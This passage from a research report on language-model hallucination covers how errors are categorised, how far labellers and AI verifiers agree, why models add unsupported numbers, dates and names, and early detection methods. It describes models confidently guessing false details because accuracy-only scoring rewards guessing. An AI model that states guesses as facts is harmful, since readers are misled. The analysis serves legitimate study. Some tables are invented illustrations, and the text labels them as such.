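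A claim missing from the source can be as vague as "the restaurant has a relaxed mood", so a high rate of missing claims doesn't show that models invent numbers, dates and names. RAGTruth comes closest to separating invented specifics from vague additions. In its answers and news summaries, evident baseless information accounts for 69.5% of the characters of hallucinated text and subtle baseless information for 13.3%. Invented figures and names should mostly count as evident, but so would an invented event with no figures or names in it.

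Precise details can also contradict the source. Of the 1,063 refuted claims in the investment memos, 774 gave a wrong value and 155 a wrong growth calculation, so 87% of the contradictions were numerical errors. The other 134 were false statements that the company had not disclosed a figure. Company documents give a value for almost everything an analyst would mention, so a made-up number in a memo is likely to conflict with a real one. The same number in an answer based on a short news item would more likely be unverifiable.

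*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examines summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots from brain arteries in stroke treatment, and gives hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four models. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.7% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for 30.7%. These percentages don't show whether each error was a contradiction or an unverifiable detail, because that depends on whether the report gave the side or the vessel at all. One model named an artery that the report never mentioned, which is an addition, while another error described a successful operation as unsuccessful.

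## How far the labels can be trusted

All these counts depend on labellers, who can miss an error or mislabel it. Missed errors lower the total, and they distort the proportions of each kind if some kinds are easier to miss than others. Disagreement about the kind of error changes the count in each category, even when labellers agree on how many claims failed.

### Agreeing that a claim fails but not how

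In this invented example, labellers A and B check the same 100 claims. Each cell gives the number of claims with that pair of labels.

| | B: supported | B: contradiction | B: unverifiable specific | B: overstatement | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 78 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| A: contradiction | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A: unverifiable specific | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| A: overstatement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
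| B's total | 80 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 100 |

On the simple question of whether a claim is supported, A and B agree on 96 claims, 78 that both accept and 18 that both reject. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875

With all four labels, they agree on 78 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 87 claims. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.653, so

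κ = (0.87 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.63

Even 0.63 overstates how well A and B agree on the kind of error, because most of their agreement is on supported claims. They choose the same kind of error for only 9 of the 18 claims they both reject, and kappa for those 18 alone is about 0.25. Both would report that 20% of claims fail, but A would conclude that unverifiable specifics outnumber overstatements by 12 to 5, and B would conclude the reverse.

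Real studies show the same pattern, though it is often milder. When Bekhouche and colleagues compared their experts' labels with a reviewer's, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the narrow type. The annotators who checked *HalluScope* (2026), a test set with 12 error types, usually agreed that a marked passage was wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of errors in the logs of industrial AI agents, compared an AI judge's labels with people's. Kappa was at least 0.595 for types of error that a labeller could recognise from nearby text, and at most 0.211 for types that required comparing several steps. According to the study, two qualified reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a claim was fabricated or wrongly inferred.

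High agreement doesn't make the labels correct either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that counted a false statement against an AI agent even if the agent was only reporting what a teammate had said. Three new judges labelled the same outputs and agreed well on whether an agent had asserted the false statement itself (Fleiss's kappa 0.763). In one set of trials, counting only those assertions cut the average error rate from 28.9% to 12.5%. When the researchers scored the new judges' labels by the old rule, the rate was 27.3%, so the problem was the rule. Adding more judges who followed the same rule would not have revealed the problem.

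### Errors that the first annotators missed

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination more than nine times in ten, but a later review found that they had missed a great many hallucinations. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged the original labels too incomplete to test a new detector fairly, because a detector that found an unmarked error would be penalized for a false alarm. They therefore revised the labels for RAGTruth's test set of 2,675 responses.

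A language model first checked every response and flagged 1,546 (58%) where its judgement differed from the original label. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged response independently and settled their differences by discussion. They left the other responses unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding the labels more than 98% accurate. The new version has about 1.7 times as many responses with a hallucination and 3.1 times as many marked spans as the original. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 responses.

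The researchers sorted the 3,540 added spans by type.

| Type | Added spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the response calls it "a common route" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, but the response gives 100 passengers and 5 crew |
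| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | A student society would have to establish financial harm in order to sue, but the response states that it cannot |
| Prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | The source names "Joe Doe", and the response changes this to "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

Unsupported generalisations and inferences stated as fact together make up 56.2% of the additions. Both types go further than the source, so overstatement is probably what the first annotators missed most. However, these types only loosely match this report's categories. Changing "easiest" to "common" replaces one claim with another rather than strengthening it, and "cannot" arguably contradicts a source that leaves the question open. The figures also do not give the share of each kind that the annotators missed, which would require the same breakdown of the spans they did mark.

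The new labels suggest that the original 13.3% share for subtle baseless information, such as inferred opinions, was too low. They don't show whether additions still outnumber contradictions, because a single new type can include both. For example, "John Doe" probably comes from the model's prior knowledge, but it also contradicts the source.

The new labels also have weaknesses. People rechecked only the responses that the AI auditor selected, so an error that both it and the original annotators missed would remain unmarked. Some additions may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. The two reviewers also tested their own detector on the labels they had revised. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.845, compared with 0.724 for the best competitor. But independent evidence also suggests that the original annotators missed many errors. In RAGTruth++, a separate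 project covering 408 of the responses, two annotators raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The new detector beat its competitors on those labels too, so the reviewers' revisions can't be the only reason for its lead.

Labelling errors also affect how good a detector appears. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) deliberately corrupted 15% of a test set's labels. Random corruption made detectors look worse than they were, because it mislabelled easy cases that they had judged correctly.

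### Strict and lenient verifiers

AI judges and other *verifiers*, programs that decide whether evidence supports a claim, can differ so much in strictness that a single error rate means little. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), for example, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from comments on the discussion site Reddit. It used two verifiers to check 2,000 claims from these answers: MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of checking, and GPT-4o-mini, instructed to act as a judge.

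Each verifier compared every claim with three sets of comments:

- those quoted in the answer
- those listed as sources but not quoted
- the eight most similar comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not shown

MiniCheck found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Both rejected 8.7% of claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. They gave the same overall verdict on 77.6% of claims. Chance alone would produce 66.5% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. Kappa was 0.42 for the quoted comments alone, but only 0.09 for comments that the answer didn't show. Support in those comments may be harder to recognise because the answers paraphrase heavily and combine information from several people.

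Most of the gap between the two verifiers seems to come from MiniCheck being stricter. It rejected 79% of the claims that GPT-4o-mini rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected only 30% of those that MiniCheck rejected. Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, at 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Goyal and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of subjects more than the rates.

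The spread was similar for scientific answers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, five verifiers checked the same citations and found between about 3% and 18% of them unsupported. The study also measured agreement on what to flag. If two verifiers both flag a citations, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags, this agreement is

2a / (2a + b + c)

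This measure ignores the citations that both accept, which are usually the large majority. It was only 0.27 to 0.30 for the three verifiers that gave numerical scores, and it comes to about 0.44 on the Reddit figures.

Testing a verifier against human labels helps, but the results may not hold for other material. On 208 human-labelled pairs of claim and passage from scientific papers, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but also rejected 54% of the supported ones. The strictest verifier rejected 75% of the supported claims. If it had rejected supported claims at that rate in the AI-written answers, it would have flagged most of their citations, but no verifier flagged more than about 18%. Using the test's error rates to correct the share of citations flagged in those answers would therefore give meaningless results.

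Verifiers can be too strict about exact details in particular. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, built a system that checks claims in peer reviews against the paper under review. As a control, they also gave it 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, all of which it should have marked as supported. With passages retrieved from each paper, five language models failed to do so for roughly 10% to 26% of the claims, depending on the model and the search method. The researchers examined 150 of these errors, 30 from each model:

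- 83 (55.3%) came from demanding too exact a match. The model had the right passage but wouldn't accept the claim because the passage didn't repeat some fine detail, such as a count or a reference to an appendix.
- 54 (36.0%) came from the search, which hadn't found the supporting passage.
- 13 (8.7%) were outputs that the program couldn't read as a label.

Every claim in this test was supported, so the test could reveal false alarms but not missed errors. False alarms can inflate counts of invented details. If a judge rejected 10% of sound claims, and 55% of those rejections came from demanding too exact a match, about 5.5% of all sound claims would seem to have an unsupported detail. That is about the share of General claims that the three judges in the YouTube audit labelled "unverifiable". Those judges had instructions to accept fair summaries, so they may have made this mistake less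 often, but nobody has checked how often they did.

Some models also favour one label. Qwen3-8B, one of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen in the test, marked 60.5% of one set of review claims as partially supported, compared with 38.8% in the reference labels. A count of "partially supported" claims from this model would reflect this bias as much as the claims themselves.

### Contested cases

Careful readers would disagree about how to label some claims. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two labels for these claims. A *questionable* claim is one that only some people would call a hallucination, as when a train "2 hours 45 minutes" late becomes "almost 3 hours" late. A *benign* claim goes beyond the source but is supported by common knowledge or sensible inference. For example, a summary calls a university's student body diverse because the source reports that students come from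 90 nations and 23% belong to minorities. The researchers call all other hallucinations *unwanted*. Their examples include turning "Penguins cannot fly" into "No birds can fly", so overstatements count as errors in this scheme but don't have their own category.

Eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, labelled 750 summaries on which existing detectors had tended to disagree. They worked alone at first, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.749 for telling summaries without errors from those with unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.679 with "benign" as a third label, and 0.582 when the third label was "questionable" instead and benign claims were counted as consistent with the source.

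Counting different labels changed both the error rates and the ranking of the models. The next table gives the share of summaries with a hallucination for four of the ten models, all now several generations old. The summaries were hard cases, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
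| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (joint 1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (joint 3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9th) | 77.3% (8th) | 84.0% (8th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh mainly because it often added benign material. The last column is better for a hospital that wants summaries to contain only what is in the record, though a reader who welcomes accurate background might prefer the first.

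A large sample doesn't cancel out this kind of disagreement, because the errors tend to go in one direction. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* examined labels that were meant to show whether answers were true but in effect measured how closely they matched a reference answer. These labels often counted correct extra detail as hallucination. When the researchers removed the extra detail, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

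### What the remedies cost

Using several judges is the most obvious remedy, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies pairs of sentences to label as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority choice served as the correct answer. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

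n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. On one set of 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so these accuracies are probably lower than they would be on ordinary claims.

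The shared mistakes also distorted the categories. All nine judges were wrong about 51 pairs in the first set, and in about half of these they saw a contradiction where people mostly saw none. A panel with that bias would count too many contradictions and too few unverifiable claims.

Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than any of its members, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Mixing model families helped more than giving the same model different instructions. With a panel, researchers also don't need to know in advance which judge is best. However, each extra judge adds roughly one more set of fees, with little benefit after the first few. Three judges may also choose three different labels, leaving no majority, as happened with the nail claim in the YouTube audit.

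Once a study has used two judges, reporting a range takes almost no extra work. For Reddit Answers, the range would run from 8.7%, the share of claims that both verifiers rejected, to 31.1%, the share that at least one rejected. This range reflects the verifiers' disagreement, but it is too wide for many purposes and may not contain the true rate, because both verifiers can miss the same error or wrongly reject the same claim. For counts by category, each judge's totals need their own column. In the invented example, averaging A's and B's totals would give 8.5 claims for each of the two disputed errors and hide the disagreement.

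*Adjudication*, in which people settle the disputed labels, is more reliable but takes much longer. For Peerify, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first labelled 800 review claims, using the authors' replies to the reviewers as evidence. They agreed on 60%, and a person decided the other 320. For 26 of those, the person chose a label that neither model had proposed. Factual claims needed a human decision slightly more often than matters of opinion (41.4% against 38.2%), apparently because the models had to find one particular fact in a long discussion or paper. At the same overall rate of disagreement, the YouTube audit's 11,943 claims would need nearly 4,800 human decisions.

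When two people labelled 300 of the claims from scratch, they agreed with the adjudicated labels on 90.3%. Of the 29 disagreements, 20 involved "partially supported" and only 3 were between "supported" and "not supported". That is a good result, but adjudication normally reviews only claims on which the first two labellers disagree, so it can't correct mistakes they share.

It takes less of people's time to label a sample and set the verifier's threshold from it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* does this with citations that people have marked as unsupported. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the aim is to catch at least 90% of such errors. The researchers would sort the citations by the verifier's score for support, from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. The 90% guarantee holds only if new errors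 resemble those in the sample, and a weak verifier will meet the target only by flagging many sound citations as well. The guarantee also covers only whether a citation has support, so people would have to label the kind of error too in order to check counts by category.

Graded labels such as "questionable" and "benign" let readers decide what to count, but they lower agreement and slow down labelling. Using fewer categories has the opposite effect. If A and B merged "unverifiable specific" with "overstatement", they would agree on 94 of the 100 claims, and kappa would rise from 0.63 to 0.82. Contradictions would still have their own label, but the counts would no longer show whether models invent details more often than they exaggerate. A study can avoid that loss by collecting detailed labels, merging them only for its headline figure and publishing both versions.

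## Why models add details that no source supports

Both strict and lenient judges find numbers, dates and names in AI answers that don't appear in the sources. Researchers have proposed explanations that involve facts the model never learned, facts it learned but can't reliably recall, and the tests developers use to compare models. Most of the experiments asked models questions without giving them any documents, so they explain why a model gets a detail wrong better than why it adds one to an answer based on a source.

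### Facts with no pattern

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of OpenAI's 2025 paper, argues that pretraining leads to false details even if every statement in the training text is true.

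Some facts follow from a pattern, and others don't. Spelling mostly follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples and apply it to new words. A model can't work out a person's birthday this way, because nothing else about the person reveals it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls these *systematic* and *arbitrary* facts, terms from a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala. Most of what this report calls unverifiable specifics, such as dates, names and titles, are arbitrary facts.

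Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The mathematical argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the base model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. Then

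err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it has sorted as valid and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the model can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones, it sorts about half of them wrongly, and the formula puts its error rate near 100%.

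For arbitrary facts, the 2025 version gives a more specific bound. Let s be the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. Then, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum is slightly rounded, since the formula gives 18.0% with 100 million training examples, 364 wrong answers per person and δ = 0. The 20% of facts that appear once is a share of mentions, not people. If the training data mention 20 people's birthdays once each and 8 people's ten times each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once.

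The share of facts that a model has seen only once should predict its errors on facts it has never seen, because of a statistical result that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published. If a fifth of the items in a sample have turned up only once, about a fifth of the items still to come will be new. A model that imitates its training text will give a birthday for an unfamiliar person about as often as real text does, but it has nothing to base the date on. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model will decline only as often as the text does.

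The experimental support comes from small systems. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. *Innovation* (2026) tested n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on about 3,000 customer reviews. The more often a model produced something absent from its training data, the more often five judges found hallucinations. This held even though the experiment probably violated some of the theory's assumptions. But n-gram models are far simpler than the systems people use today.

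The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Developers train base models further before release, which can change their calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this further training, but less closely afterward. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. So the bound explains where false details come from, but not why finished products still produce them.

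Biographies usually include a date of birth, so a model that imitates biographies will include one too, whether or not it has learned the date. Similarly, journalists' introductions to news stories often include outside material. A model trained to write summaries by imitating these introductions would learn to add details that aren't in its source, even though it lacks the journalists' knowledge of the story.

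### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than saying "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for a guess is

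p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for no answer, and deducts L points for a wrong one. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score from guessing is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only when p is above a chosen threshold t, the test should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a guess that is 30% likely to be right |
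|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

(The 2025 version pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

Tests of this kind reward precision as well as guessing. If the question asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" earns the same as "I don't know", even if it is correct, while "30 September" has a chance of being marked right. A model that has learned only the season can therefore expect a higher score if it names a day.

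The way long answers are scored can also encourage models to add doubtful details. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected FActScore if that claim is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim. For an answer at ChatGPT's 2023 average of 58.3%, adding a detail that was 60% likely to be right would have raised the expected score, even though two in five such details would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations. Several of the other tests also use a language model to grade answers as right or wrong, and it may sometimes accept a wrong guess.

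People who rate answers during training may also prefer specific answers, especially if they have no time to check the details. That would make models more likely to add unsupported details, but the effect of training on human ratings is hard to predict. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which such training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories.

Kalai and colleagues also tested how a remedy affects scores. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice. If the two answers disagreed, the model declined to answer. They report that this reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced right ones. A developer who compared the versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject the one that made fewer errors. Similarly, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, has a slightly higher accuracy score on SimpleQA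 than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines.

This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing they cause. Current models differ too much for a single cause to be likely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, reports a *hallucination rate*:

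hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The first four figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
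| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

These rates are not shares of all answers. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With its rate of 50%, this implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon are about 48% and 2%. The rates also slightly understate how often models guess, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

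Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet Artificial Analysis ranks it second for accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of only 8%. The rate can also change with reasoning effort, as Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

Some rankings now penalise wrong guesses. In its overall index of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, the penalty can be larger than these weights suggest. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. One more right answer would add 0.1 points to its index score, while one wrong answer would raise its hallucination rate to 2% and lower the score by the same amount. Guessing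 would therefore raise the score, on average, only if the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. GPT-6.2 Astra still came second in the index, because the other tests carry far more weight.

### Which details a model will guess

A model may invent an answer to one question about an unfamiliar thing and decline to answer another. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this depends partly on how the model stores the relation between the thing and the answer. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company and its chief executive or a star and its constellation, so the right response was always to decline.

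They measured the relations using real examples. Inside a model, a word or name corresponds to a list of numbers. For each relation, the researchers looked for one formula that would turn the numbers for a subject, s, into those for its answer, o:

o ≈ Ws + b

W and b are the same for every subject. The formula was fitted to three-quarters of the examples and tested on the rest. A relation is more *linear* the more the formula improves on using the subject's own numbers as the prediction.

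Models invented answers more often for the more linear relations. For example, one model placed an invented star called Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. The correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers was between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 0.90 in a model with 24 billion, and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared formula makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible answer even for a subject it has never seen.

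The kind of relation also affects the kind of error. When the models gave wrong answers about real subjects, their answers for linear relations were more often real things of the right type. One model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. For less linear relations, the models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. A search for Salomon Menuhin will soon raise doubts, but Nike is a real company, so a reader also has to check whether it made the part.

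The study doesn't show that linearity causes the guesses. A model may guess more readily when there are few possible answers, and there are far fewer constellations than possible names for a chief executive. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict guessing after they controlled for some simple measures of the number of possible answers, but they couldn't fully separate the two effects. When models answered questions about real subjects, they were also right more often on linear relations, so the same structure may help a model recall facts it has learned.

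Models may also have an internal mechanism that detects missing knowledge. Lu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Anthropic researchers and one by Ferrando and colleagues, as evidence that such mechanisms cause many refusals. If a mechanism responds mainly to whether a name is familiar, it could fail when the model has learned the name but not the fact in question. That would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that their models guessed more often about obscure real things than about fictitious ones.

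### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A false detail can also come from something in the model's training data. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) checked about 150,000 outputs from 14 models and divided the errors into three types by likely origin. The migraine examples are invented.

| Type | Likely origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model recalls its training data incorrectly | The training data give a reduction of 31%, and the model writes 38% |
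| B | The training data are wrong | A press release wrongly gives 38%, and the model repeats it |
| C | The model makes the detail up | The training data give no figure, and the model writes 38% |

If the passage supplied to the model gives no figure, all three errors get the same label, "unverifiable specific", so the label can't show which one happened. The mathematical bound assumes training data without errors, so it doesn't cover type B. Tracing an error to its origin is difficult even with access to the training data, and *HALoGEN* lists this among its limitations.

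*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* offers a test that needs no training data. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in different words, with different instructions and with different settings for how the model chooses its words. None of the changes added information. They then labelled each question as follows:

- *semantic illusion*, if at least one version produced the right answer
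- *expressed uncertainty*, if no version did but the model admitted uncertainty at least once
- *confabulation*, if every version produced a confident wrong answer

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general-knowledge questions.

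| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same, plus a version that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the wrong answers were therefore about facts that the models could produce when prompted with different wording. This suggests that failed recall is a common cause of false details, at least in small models. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", most of the confabulations became admissions of uncertainty, which suggests that the models had some signal that they lacked the fact but didn't normally use it.

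Both results depend on generous definitions, though. One right answer to any version is enough for a question to count as a semantic illusion, and the median share of rephrasings that the models answered correctly was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, particularly where a question has few plausible answers. Similarly, one "I don't know" is enough to move a question out of confabulation, so the drop from 36% to 4% doesn't mean that the models declined nearly all the questions they couldn't answer. Trying more versions can also turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on missing knowledge.

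### Memory mixed with sources

When a model is given a document, a detail it adds may come from what it learned in training. The reviewers who relabelled RAGTruth attributed only 8.1% of the added spans to prior knowledge, but they could judge the origin only from the text, where a remembered detail can look the same as an invented one.

The share of added details that are true gives a better clue to where they come from. A model that picked a birthday at random would be right about once in 365 tries. For every system tested in *AgenticFinBench*, more than two in five of the claims missing from the agents' material were true. Random guessing would be very unlikely to produce so many correct figures. Some of the true claims may have been easy inferences or general statements, but many of the rest probably came from knowledge the models had stored. In contrast, nearly all the details that models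 added to the 2020 news summaries were wrong, which suggests guessing or faulty recall.

A researcher can investigate a detail by asking the model the same question several times without the document. If it always gives 38%, the figure probably comes from training, though it could still be wrong. If it gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, it is more likely to be guessing. The researcher can also change a fact in the document. If the passage says that 120 adults took part in a trial and the researcher changes this to 135, an answer that still gives 120 can't have taken the number from the altered passage.

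Giving a model access to documents reduces its reliance on memory but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval has reduced hallucinations in a number of studies, but that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer. This happens when a search returns the right paper but not the required figure, which may be one reason why models in Fan and colleagues' test cited real papers that didn't support their claims.

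### More room for additions than contradictions

Additions outnumber contradictions partly because a passage leaves out far more than it includes. The migraine passage states how many adults took part, what the drug may do and that some patients felt sick. It omits the dose, the length of the trial, the country, the patients' ages, the researchers' names and many other things. A made-up detail about any of these can't contradict the passage unless the passage implies some limit on it.

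The number of missing facts isn't enough to explain the pattern, because a model mostly writes about what its source covers. What matters is how often it goes further. Suppose an answer makes 90 claims on points that the source covers and gets 2% of them wrong. It also makes 10 claims on points that the source leaves open. The expected number of contradictions is

90 × 0.02 = 1.8

All 10 of the other claims are unsupported, so additions outnumber contradictions by 5.6 to one. A claim about something the sources don't cover can't pass even if it is true, whereas claims about what they do cover usually pass. So the ratio doesn't show that the model is more prone to inventing details than to misreading sources.

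Checking the same answer against more evidence changes the number of errors of each type. If a web search shows whether 8 of the 10 unverifiable claims are true, and half of those 8 are false, the count becomes 5.8 contradictions and 2 unverifiable claims. This calculation doesn't apply to overstatements, which concern points that the source does cover.

### Other explanations for the audit figures

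A claim can also fail a check even though the model took it from a document. The model may have cited the wrong document, the labeller may have seen only part of the right one, or the judge may have failed to recognise the support. Researchers can look for evidence of each explanation.

| Explanation | What a further check should find |
|---|---|
| The model guessed | The detail is often false and changes when the model answers again |
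| The detail came from parametric knowledge | The model gives the same detail without any documents |
| The model cited the wrong document | Another document that the model read supports the claim |
| The labeller's evidence was incomplete | The full page or video supports the claim |
| The judge was too strict | People who read the same evidence accept the claim |

Wrong citations can account for a large part of an apparent error rate. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, about three-quarters of Claude Opus 5's apparent failures disappeared when the researchers found better quotes in the sections it had read. Copying quotes word for word is harder than naming a source, so wrong citations may account for a smaller share of apparent errors in systems that only have to link to a page.

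Incomplete evidence seems to matter less in the YouTube audit, where most of the unsupported claims were still unsupported even when the judge had the video. It could have a larger effect in the audit of Google's overviews, which left out the text of social media and video pages.

That leaves guesses, parametric knowledge, wrong citations and strict judging as possible causes of the remaining failures in the YouTube audit. The audit's regressions can't separate parametric knowledge from wrong citations, but searching the other videos cited in the same answer would help. If one of them contained the missing detail, the claim would have a source and only the citation would be wrong.

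## Which errors are caught, and how each is repaired

Some errors are much easier to detect than others, depending on the kind of error and the method used. A detector that looks for an answer's words in its source can find most unsupported details but miss most contradictions.

### Looking for each word in the source

Yamada and Arase built a detector on the idea that the source usually makes a faithful word predictable and an invented one unpredictable. It checks an answer one word at a time:

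1. It hides the word and leaves the rest of the answer in place.
2. A small language model with 0.4 billion parameters reads the source and the answer together. It turns the gap and every source word into lists of numbers.
3. The program finds the source word whose numbers are closest to those of the gap. The closeness is the confidence score, and the matching word shows a reader where to look in the source.
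4. If the score is below 0.68, the program flags the hidden word.

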